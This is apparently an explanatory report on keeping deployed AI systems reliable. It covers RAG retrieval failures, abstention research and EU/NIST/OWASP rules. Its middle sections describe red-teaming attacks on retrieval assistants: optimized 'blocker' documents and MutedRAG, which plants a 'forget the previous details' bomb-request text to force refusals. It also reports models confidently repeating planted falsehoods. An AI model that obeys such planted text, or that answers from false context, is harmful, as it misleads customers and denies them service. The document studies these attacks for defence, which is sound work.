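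If a service receives configuration data it cannot use, Cloudflare prefers that it fail stale, meaning it keeps using the last known good configuration. If that isn't possible, the service fails open or closed. The engineers chose between the two for each kind of failure by asking whether reduced service was better than none. For Bot Management, they chose to fail open, so websites would stay online with weaker protection against bots.

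Failing open suits a news website that would otherwise lose all its visitors during an outage. It is less suitable for a concert ticket shop, because bots could buy all the tickets within minutes. Cloudflare said in an earlier statement of its plans that it expected some services to let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

Cloudflare estimates that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system stopped it. This is plausible for a fault that causes a crash, but the older proxy's bot scores of zero would be harder to catch because the pages still loaded. A gradual release stops such a silent fault only if engineers also monitor the scores, for example by tracking the share of visitors that the model classes as bots.

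Gradual release also delays useful changes. If a new bot-detection file had to pass through six stages of five minutes each, the last websites would receive it half an hour late. An attacker with a new kind of bot would have an extra half hour to use it against those websites.

### When retrieval finds too little

A retrieval failure is easy to overlook because a language model can write an answer without any documents. Suppose the support assistant's index is down and the program gives the model an empty list of passages. The model has probably seen many returns policies in training, so it tells a customer that she has 30 days to return a refurbished blender. This looks like any other answer from the assistant, so she can't tell that no company document supports it, and the company's error monitor shows nothing unusual.

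The program should treat a failed search differently from one that works but finds nothing. After a failed search, it can try a backup copy of the index or tell the customer that the assistant is temporarily unavailable. If the search worked but found no relevant passage, the assistant should say that it has no document on the subject and refer the customer to the staff.

More often, the retriever returns passages on the right subject that don't contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question $Q$ and a set of passages $C$ as having sufficient context if some answer $A'$ is plausible given the information in $C$. Passages that are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory are insufficient. Checking this doesn't require the correct answer, so software can do it before replying to a user. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels of sufficiency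 on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

Joren and colleagues found that models declined to answer less often when they had retrieved documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of the questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% without retrieval and 19% with it. Some of this drop is desirable, since the documents often contained the answer. But when the context was insufficient, the models still gave wrong answers in many cases instead of declining.

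Refusing every question with insufficient context would be too strict. The best models in the study answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. The researchers believe this was mostly because the models had learned the answers in training. Sometimes a passage supplied one missing fact and the model had learned the rest.

The researchers therefore combined two signals, the sufficiency label and the model's own estimate of its chance of being right. A simple statistical model used both to predict whether an answer would be wrong, and the system declined to answer if the risk was above a chosen limit. Compared with using the model's confidence alone, this raised the share of correct answers among the questions the system did answer. The largest gain for each model ranged from 2 to 10 percentage points, but Gemma 27B showed no gain on one difficult set of questions. Training models to reply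 "I don't know" worked less well, since the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

The operator has to choose the limit, as with the fraud scorer. Suppose a wrong answer costs the appliance maker $50 on average, and referring a customer to the staff costs $5. The assistant should then answer only if its chance of being wrong is below 10%. But for a returns policy, a model's general knowledge is little reason to trust its answer, so the company may prefer to require a supporting passage every time.

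### When passages are outdated, false or contradictory

If a returns policy expired yesterday and no new one has arrived, the assistant can quote it with its date and advise the customer to confirm it. If the expired document is a safety instruction, such as how much descaler to use, the assistant should decline to quote it and refer the customer to the staff.

A false passage can meet the definition of sufficient context, which requires a plausible answer but not a true one. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested how much this matters with three small models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Setiawan created each misleading passage by replacing the correct answer in a passage with a false one, such as the name of a different singer. The model received this passage with four others that did not contain the answer, so the right response was to decline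 to answer.

Models instructed to decline if the context was insufficient answered at most 1% of the questions when the answer was missing. When a misleading passage was present, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted falsehood. The table compares this instruction with four other methods.

| Method | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with good passages |
|---|---|---|
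| No instruction to decline | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to decline if information is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Comparison with the model's own answer | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Search for contradictions by a second model | 14.0% | 54.7% |

The fourth method runs the same question through the model without any passages. If the model gives a confident answer that differs from the one based on the passages, the system declines to answer. This prevented most of the harm, but the system also declined two thirds of the questions for which it had good passages. Without passages, the models answered only 12% of the questions in the misleading test correctly, so the method often checked good answers against wrong ones.

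The fifth method checks whether any passage contradicts the model's own answer. It kept more of the good answers but failed when the model's own answer contained the same falsehood as the planted passage. Setiawan presents both methods as diagnostic tools, not as defences to deploy. The study did not test larger models, which may have learned more facts and may be better at assessing the passages.

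*Astute RAG* (2024) describes a more elaborate way to use a model's own knowledge. The model first writes its own passages about the question from what it knows. It then labels these and the retrieved passages by source, and groups them by whether they agree. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), the model then writes an answer from each group and picks the most reliable, based on signs such as the sources and how many passages agree. The *Astute RAG* paper reports better results than earlier methods at every level of retrieval quality. However, the method did little against PoisonedRAG in RAG Security Bench.

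Checking company documents against the model's own knowledge can even do harm. If the model is confident that shops accept returns for 30 days, but the appliance maker's policy for refurbished goods is 14 days, the check will wrongly treat the model's memory as evidence against the true policy.

When retrieved passages contradict each other, a company's software can use information the model lacks to rank official policy above forum posts and newer signed versions above older ones. If two official documents still disagree, the assistant can quote both with their dates and ask staff to resolve the conflict. Setiawan cites an estimate that about a quarter of contexts retrieved from the open web contain conflicting information.

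### Attacks that make an assistant refuse

An assistant that declines to answer whenever its passages disagree is easy to disable. A prankster could stop it from answering questions about returns by planting one forum post that contradicts the returns policy. Refusals also attract less suspicion than false answers. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) points out that users cannot fact-check a refusal and that language models often refuse for harmless reasons. It suggests that a business might use such an attack to keep bad reviews out of AI summaries, or that an employee might use one to hide customer complaints.

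The attack adds one "blocker" document for each target question. The attacker can ask the assistant questions and edit the document, but does not know which models the assistant uses. The document starts with the question, so that the retriever will find it, followed by 50 tokens that are initially all exclamation marks. The attacker's program picks one token, tries 32 replacements and asks the assistant the question with each version in place. It keeps the version that brings the assistant's reply closest to a refusal, then moves to another token.

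The blocker documents stopped 28% to 73% of the answers from six open models, depending on the model, retriever and questions. More than 97% of the documents reached the prompt for their target question, and none appeared for any other question in the test. Documents prepared on the small models blocked at most 13% of answers from larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Documents prepared directly against GPT-4o blocked one answer in a test of only ten questions.

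The method took an average of 160 rounds, or about 5,000 questions to the assistant, for each blocker. Limiting how often one account can ask the same question would make this much harder. The finished blockers are also gibberish, with an average perplexity of 291, compared with 16 for normal passages, so a perplexity filter catches most of them. Rewording the customer's question reduced the success rate to 16% or less, but the rewording itself stopped the assistant from answering 5% to 14% of questions. Retrieving ten passages instead of five helped only a little. With Llama 2 7B, it reduced the attack's success rate from 66% to 51%.

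An attacker can also exploit a model's safety training. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MutedRAG, an attack that plants a text telling the model to forget the previous details and explain how to build a bomb. The model refuses, so the customer who asked about a blender gets a refusal instead of an answer.

In the simplest version of MutedRAG, the attacker puts the target question in front of the attack text and needs no access to the retriever or trial questions. With GPT-4, this blocked 79% of the answers on HotpotQA and 25% on both Natural Questions and MS-MARCO. Suo and colleagues excluded questions that the system had refused before the attack. A second version, for an attacker who knows the retriever, groups similar questions so that one text can block several. Each text reached an average of 4.7 questions on HotpotQA but only about one on Natural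 Questions. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

Rewording the question did not weaken MutedRAG, probably because its instruction works regardless of the exact question, whereas Shafran and colleagues' tokens are tailored to one wording. Retrieving more passages made MutedRAG slightly more successful. A perplexity filter could detect it because the text changes subject abruptly from the target question to a bomb, though the researchers expect an attacker could write a smoother transition.

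Stronger safety training may make these attacks easier. In Shafran and colleagues' tests, the model most vulnerable to blocker documents was Llama 2 7B, which a well-known benchmark had ranked the most trustworthy of those they compared. That ranking covered only a few small models, so it doesn't establish a general rule.

If an assistant refuses a question it answered yesterday, the software can try again using only approved documents. This avoids both kinds of planted text if the attacker could write only to the forum. The company should also count refusals separately for each important topic, since a blocked answer about refurbished blenders would hardly affect the total number of refusals.

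### Text that wastes computing time

Xu and colleagues find that research on availability attacks centres on refusals and degraded answers. A planted text could also make a model do unnecessary work, for example by presenting a long puzzle as a necessary step in answering the question. The final answer might still be correct, in which case checking it would not reveal the attack.

Suppose the support assistant normally takes 5 seconds per answer and can write 20 answers at once, so it can handle four questions a second. If 5% of questions retrieve a planted text that makes the model take 100 seconds to answer, the average time per answer rises to 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 100 = 9.75 seconds. The assistant can then handle only about two questions a second, and even customers whose questions don't retrieve the planted text must wait.

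Limiting the time and tokens spent on each answer reduces the damage. If the software stops any answer that takes longer than 15 seconds, the average response time falls to 5.5 seconds and the assistant keeps more than 90% of its capacity. The affected 5% of customers still get no answer, so they need a fallback too. Legitimate questions that need more than 15 seconds also fail. An assistant that can search repeatedly needs a limit on the number of searches for the same reason.

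### Testing a fallback

A backup doesn't help if it depends on the component that failed. Suppose an assistant needs an index and a login service, each available 99.9% of the time, and all failures are independent. Its expected downtime is about 17.5 hours a year. Adding a second index that uses the same login service reduces this to about 8.8 hours. If the second index has its own login service, the expected downtime falls to about two minutes. An attacker who disables a shared login service makes both indexes unavailable at once.

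Cloudflare found such a dependency in its own emergency procedures. It protects its internal tools with its own security products, so an outage can lock engineers out of the tools they need to end it. Cloudflare has since created backup ways to log in to 18 important services. On 7 April 2026, more than 200 staff practised using them in a drill, after smaller teams had held their own exercises.

Shared data is easier to miss than a shared service. If the appliance maker copies its index to a backup every night, the backup will contain the same false forum post. A simpler fraud model that reads the card's hourly count from the same feature store will fail with the main model. To find these shared dependencies, engineers can list everything each fallback needs and switch off each item in turn in a test copy of the system.

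They should also test partial failures. For the fraud scorer, they could slow down the feature store, send duplicate columns, replace every value with zero, and supply data older than its age limit. For the assistant, they could remove all passages on a subject, leave only an expired policy, or add a post that contradicts the current one. Each time, they should check which fallback the system used and whether it recorded the reason. The tests should run at full load, because a fallback that works at ten payments a second may fail at 1,000.

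The payment company can also run its simpler model alongside the main one every day without acting on the simpler model's results. When cardholders later report fraud, the company can see how much fraud by ordinary thieves the simpler model would have missed. To estimate the losses from a deliberate outage, testers would have to cause one in the test copy and send payments designed to get past the simpler model.

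## Who must secure the data a deployed model reads, and what do the rules ask?

Securing live data is mostly a job for whoever controls it. For example, the company that runs an assistant can switch off its index to test a fallback, but the firm that trained the language model can't, and neither can a customer. The law assigns duties differently, however, and most official texts on the subject are only advice.

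### Who controls what

Suppose the appliance maker rents a language model from its developer and hires a software firm to build the support assistant. The assistant reads the appliance maker's policies, staff notes and customer forum, as well as a supplier's web page about descaling kettles.

| Party | What it controls | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The weights and how it trains them | Make the model less likely to obey instructions in documents, and publish how often it still does |
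| Software firm | The search, permission filter, prompt and tools | Search only permitted passages, limit the assistant's actions, build fallbacks |
| Appliance maker | The choice of sources and who may write to them | Review changes, set expiry dates, remove false posts |
| Kettle supplier | Its own web page | Protect the website, sign the page, announce corrections |
| Customer | Her questions and forum posts | Compare an answer with the official policy and report mistakes |

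Some failures happen because each party thinks another has done a job. The software firm may assume that everything it receives for indexing is public, while the appliance maker assumes that the firm copies the access lists too. The staff note about 60-day returns then reaches customers. The parties can prevent this by stating in their contract who does each task.

The customer can do the least. Many assistants carry a warning to check important answers, but a customer who had already found the official returns policy would have little reason to ask the assistant.

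### What a better model cannot fix

Suppose only one document gives the returns period for refurbished blenders, and it says 14 days. In one case this is true. In another, the true period is 30 days and a colleague has replaced the policy with a mistaken draft. If the text is identical in both cases, so is the prompt, and the model answers "14 days" with the same probability $a$. Its chances of being right in the two cases satisfy

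$$\Pr(\text{right}\mid\text{document true}) + \Pr(\text{right}\mid\text{document false}) \le a + (1-a) = 1$$

A more capable model cannot raise this total, because nothing in the prompt distinguishes the two cases. To tell them apart, the model would need a second source or a reliable record of who approved the document, and the appliance maker has to supply that.

Other failures happen where the model cannot detect them. A thief who copies embeddings from a backup never uses the language model. A competitor who collects the repair guides through 1,000 ordinary questions may look harmless in each conversation, and the operator can see the pattern only in its logs. A fraud model that receives a payment count of 1 cannot detect that the count is an hour old unless the pipeline also sends its age.

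### The NSA and CISA guidance

The main government guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It is advisory, and CISA "encouraged" defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it (*New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025).

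The agencies recommend ten practices, including provenance records, hashes, signatures, access control, encryption and regular risk assessments. They ask organisations to use reliable data sources for both training and operating AI systems. But they recommend signatures specifically for datasets used in training and other processes that change a model's parameters. Adding a document to a knowledge base doesn't change any parameters, so an operator has to extend the advice on signatures to retrieval.

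In one of the ten practices, which suits retrieval well, the agencies advise giving a system's output the same security classification as its input. If the support assistant used a staff note to write an answer, the company would restrict that answer to staff, and a shared cache could not pass it to a customer. The rule is strict, since one staff note among five passages would restrict the whole answer.

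The NSA and its partners divide responsibility for securing the data supply chain between curators, who collect and publish data, and consumers, who use data they did not produce. Curators should attach a hash to each item and certify, as far as they can, that the data contains nothing malicious or inaccurate. Consumers should check the hashes when they download the data and discard anything that does not match. For a page the assistant fetches every night, this would also discard the supplier's safety corrections, because any edit changes the page's hash.

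The agencies also suggest trusting material from the open web only when it appears on many different websites. This makes an attack harder, but an attacker like the Pravda network already has many websites. It also excludes true information that only one source publishes. The agencies advise organisations that cannot do the necessary checks to avoid web-crawled datasets until some infrastructure for establishing trust exists.

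Most of the measures against maliciously modified data apply before or during training. One is to add enough clean examples to outnumber the poisoned ones, but the agencies note that this cannot help a model that is already trained. Adding correct documents to a retrieval system, however, can help at any time, as the tests in RAG Security Bench showed.

The part on drift does cover data read during operation. The agencies recommend monitoring inputs and outputs, comparing their distributions with the training data, and regularly updating the model with current data. Their example is a data feed that changes from miles to kilometres.

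They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. Evidence from live feeds is a reason to apply this rule cautiously. Cloudflare's failure in November 2025 was abrupt but accidental, and suspicion of an attack slowed the investigation. A thief who slowly raises a card's average payment causes a gradual change on purpose. If the payment company treats that change as drift and retrains its model on the latest payments, the model may learn to accept the thief's behaviour.

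### NIST's categories and OWASP's list

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides a common vocabulary for attacks. NIST published the taxonomy in March 2025, and this appears to be the current edition. According to an OECD summary, it classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive models, it covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. For generative models, it adds supply chain attacks, direct and indirect prompt injection, misuse, and the security of agents. It also lists possible defences for each category and the limitations of those defences.

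Shared terms help the appliance maker and the software firm write a contract they both understand the same way. But a promise to "address indirect prompt injection" could mean blocking 60% of attempts or 99%, and a list of categories doesn't settle which is enough. The categories are also based on an attacker's goals, so they don't fit an accident such as the mistaken draft.

The security community OWASP publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. The entry closest to retrieval, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, covers unauthorised access, leaks between groups that share a database, embedding inversion, poisoning, and unwanted changes in the model's behaviour. An example of the last risk is a model that answered a worried student sympathetically before the developer added retrieval, but might give only dry financial advice afterwards.

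The entry recommends four kinds of protection:

- access controls built into the vector database
- checks on the content and source of new data
- review and labelling when a company combines sources
- logs of retrieval that nobody can alter

All four are sensible, but the entry sets no thresholds. Its advice to accept data only from trusted and verified sources would exclude the customer forum, so the appliance maker would have to either give up the forum's useful tips or not follow the advice. The logs also need protection, because they record questions and retrieved passages and so contain another copy of the confidential text.

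OWASP released a new edition of its top 10 security risks for LLM applications in August 2026. Vector and embedding weaknesses are now ninth on the list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. HackerDNA, a company that sells security training, reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* that the entry now also covers agent memory and caches that match similar questions.

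The article also describes how information leaks when software searches a shared index before applying permissions. Suppose the appliance maker shares an index with its competitors. A customer asks about a dangerous motor fault, the search finds five passages, and the software removes three that belong to other companies. If the customer sees two sources instead of the usual five, she can infer that another company has documents about such a fault. The time a search takes can reveal similar information. Applying permissions before the search keeps other companies' passages out of the count.

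HackerDNA reports that a community vote determined 75% of the list's ranking and data on past incidents the other 25%, so the order does not measure how often attacks happen. Prompt injection stayed first despite few recorded incidents. OWASP attributes the low number to organisations blocking attacks and so having no incident to report. That may be right, but such attacks could also be rare, or victims may fail to notice them.

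When OWASP (2026) announced the new edition of its list, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, advised companies to assume AI will sometimes be fooled and to enforce limits on what it can access and do. This leaves most of the work to the software firm and the appliance maker. A company has no legal duty to follow OWASP's advice unless it has promised to in a contract.

### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

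The EU AI Act does create legal duties. It distinguishes between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. If the software firm sells the support assistant under its own name, it is the provider and the appliance maker is the deployer. The customer and the kettle supplier whose page the assistant reads are neither.

Article 15 sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, such systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, which is broad enough to include a stale feature or a missing index. Redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans", "may" achieve this, so a backup is one way to comply but is not required for every system.

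Providers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions. If the system reads live data, that figure applies only to the data available on the day of the test.

The Act's paragraph on cybersecurity requires a system to resist unauthorised outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change its use, outputs or performance. The law firm Lewis Silkin lists data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws among the problems that technical measures must address "where appropriate". But the Act uses "data poisoning" to mean manipulating a training dataset, so the term does not clearly cover a false passage added to a knowledge base. The general duty might still cover it, though lawyers could dispute whether someone with a valid forum account is an "unauthorised" outsider.

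A deployer has a related duty under Article 26 to ensure that any input data it controls for a high-risk system is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This gives the company that fills the index some responsibility for the data, but relevant data can still be false.

### Which systems must comply, and when

Most of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes compliance difficulties partly to delays in preparing the technical standards meant to help providers meet their obligations. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new dates.

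| System | Does Article 15 apply? |
|---|---|
| The appliance maker's support assistant | No, in its ordinary use |
| The card-fraud scorer | No, because the Act excludes fraud detection from its high-risk credit category |
| A model that assesses people for loans or jobs | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |

Neither of the two example systems above has to comply, although other laws, such as data protection law, may apply to both. The amendment moved machinery to the part of the Act's annex for products regulated mainly under their own sector's law, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. For other products, the European Commission may limit particular AI Act requirements where sector law gives equal protection.

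The amendment also narrows the term "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. A system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems that only assist users do not qualify. Suppose the appliance maker builds its assistant into a kettle, and the assistant repeats a dangerous descaling ratio from an altered web page. The customer could be hurt, but the assistant would probably not be a safety component because the company intended it only to help users.

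### How would a lender show that it complies?

Article 15 will apply to live inputs in areas such as credit assessment. Suppose a lender's model reads an applicant's income and account balance from a data feed. A reasonable fail-safe plan would be to pass the application to an employee if the feed stops. But the article does not specify how old a balance may be, how many wrong decisions are acceptable during an outage, or which attacks the provider must test for. Providers could therefore claim that their systems are as resilient as possible whether they refresh balances every minute or every night.

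The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act does not clearly define these three terms. Under Article 15, the European Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually supply a test. Providers must also keep a plan for monitoring their systems after sale. But according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the Commission no longer has to set a binding template for that plan and will instead publish guidance by 2 September 2027.

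Until standards exist, the lender's provider can run its own tests, record the results, and set its own limits. It could cut off the feed during 1,000 test applications, supply month-old balances in another 1,000, and count how many decisions change. It could then set a maximum age for balances and state it in the instructions. A regulator might still find that limit too generous, but could challenge a specific figure.
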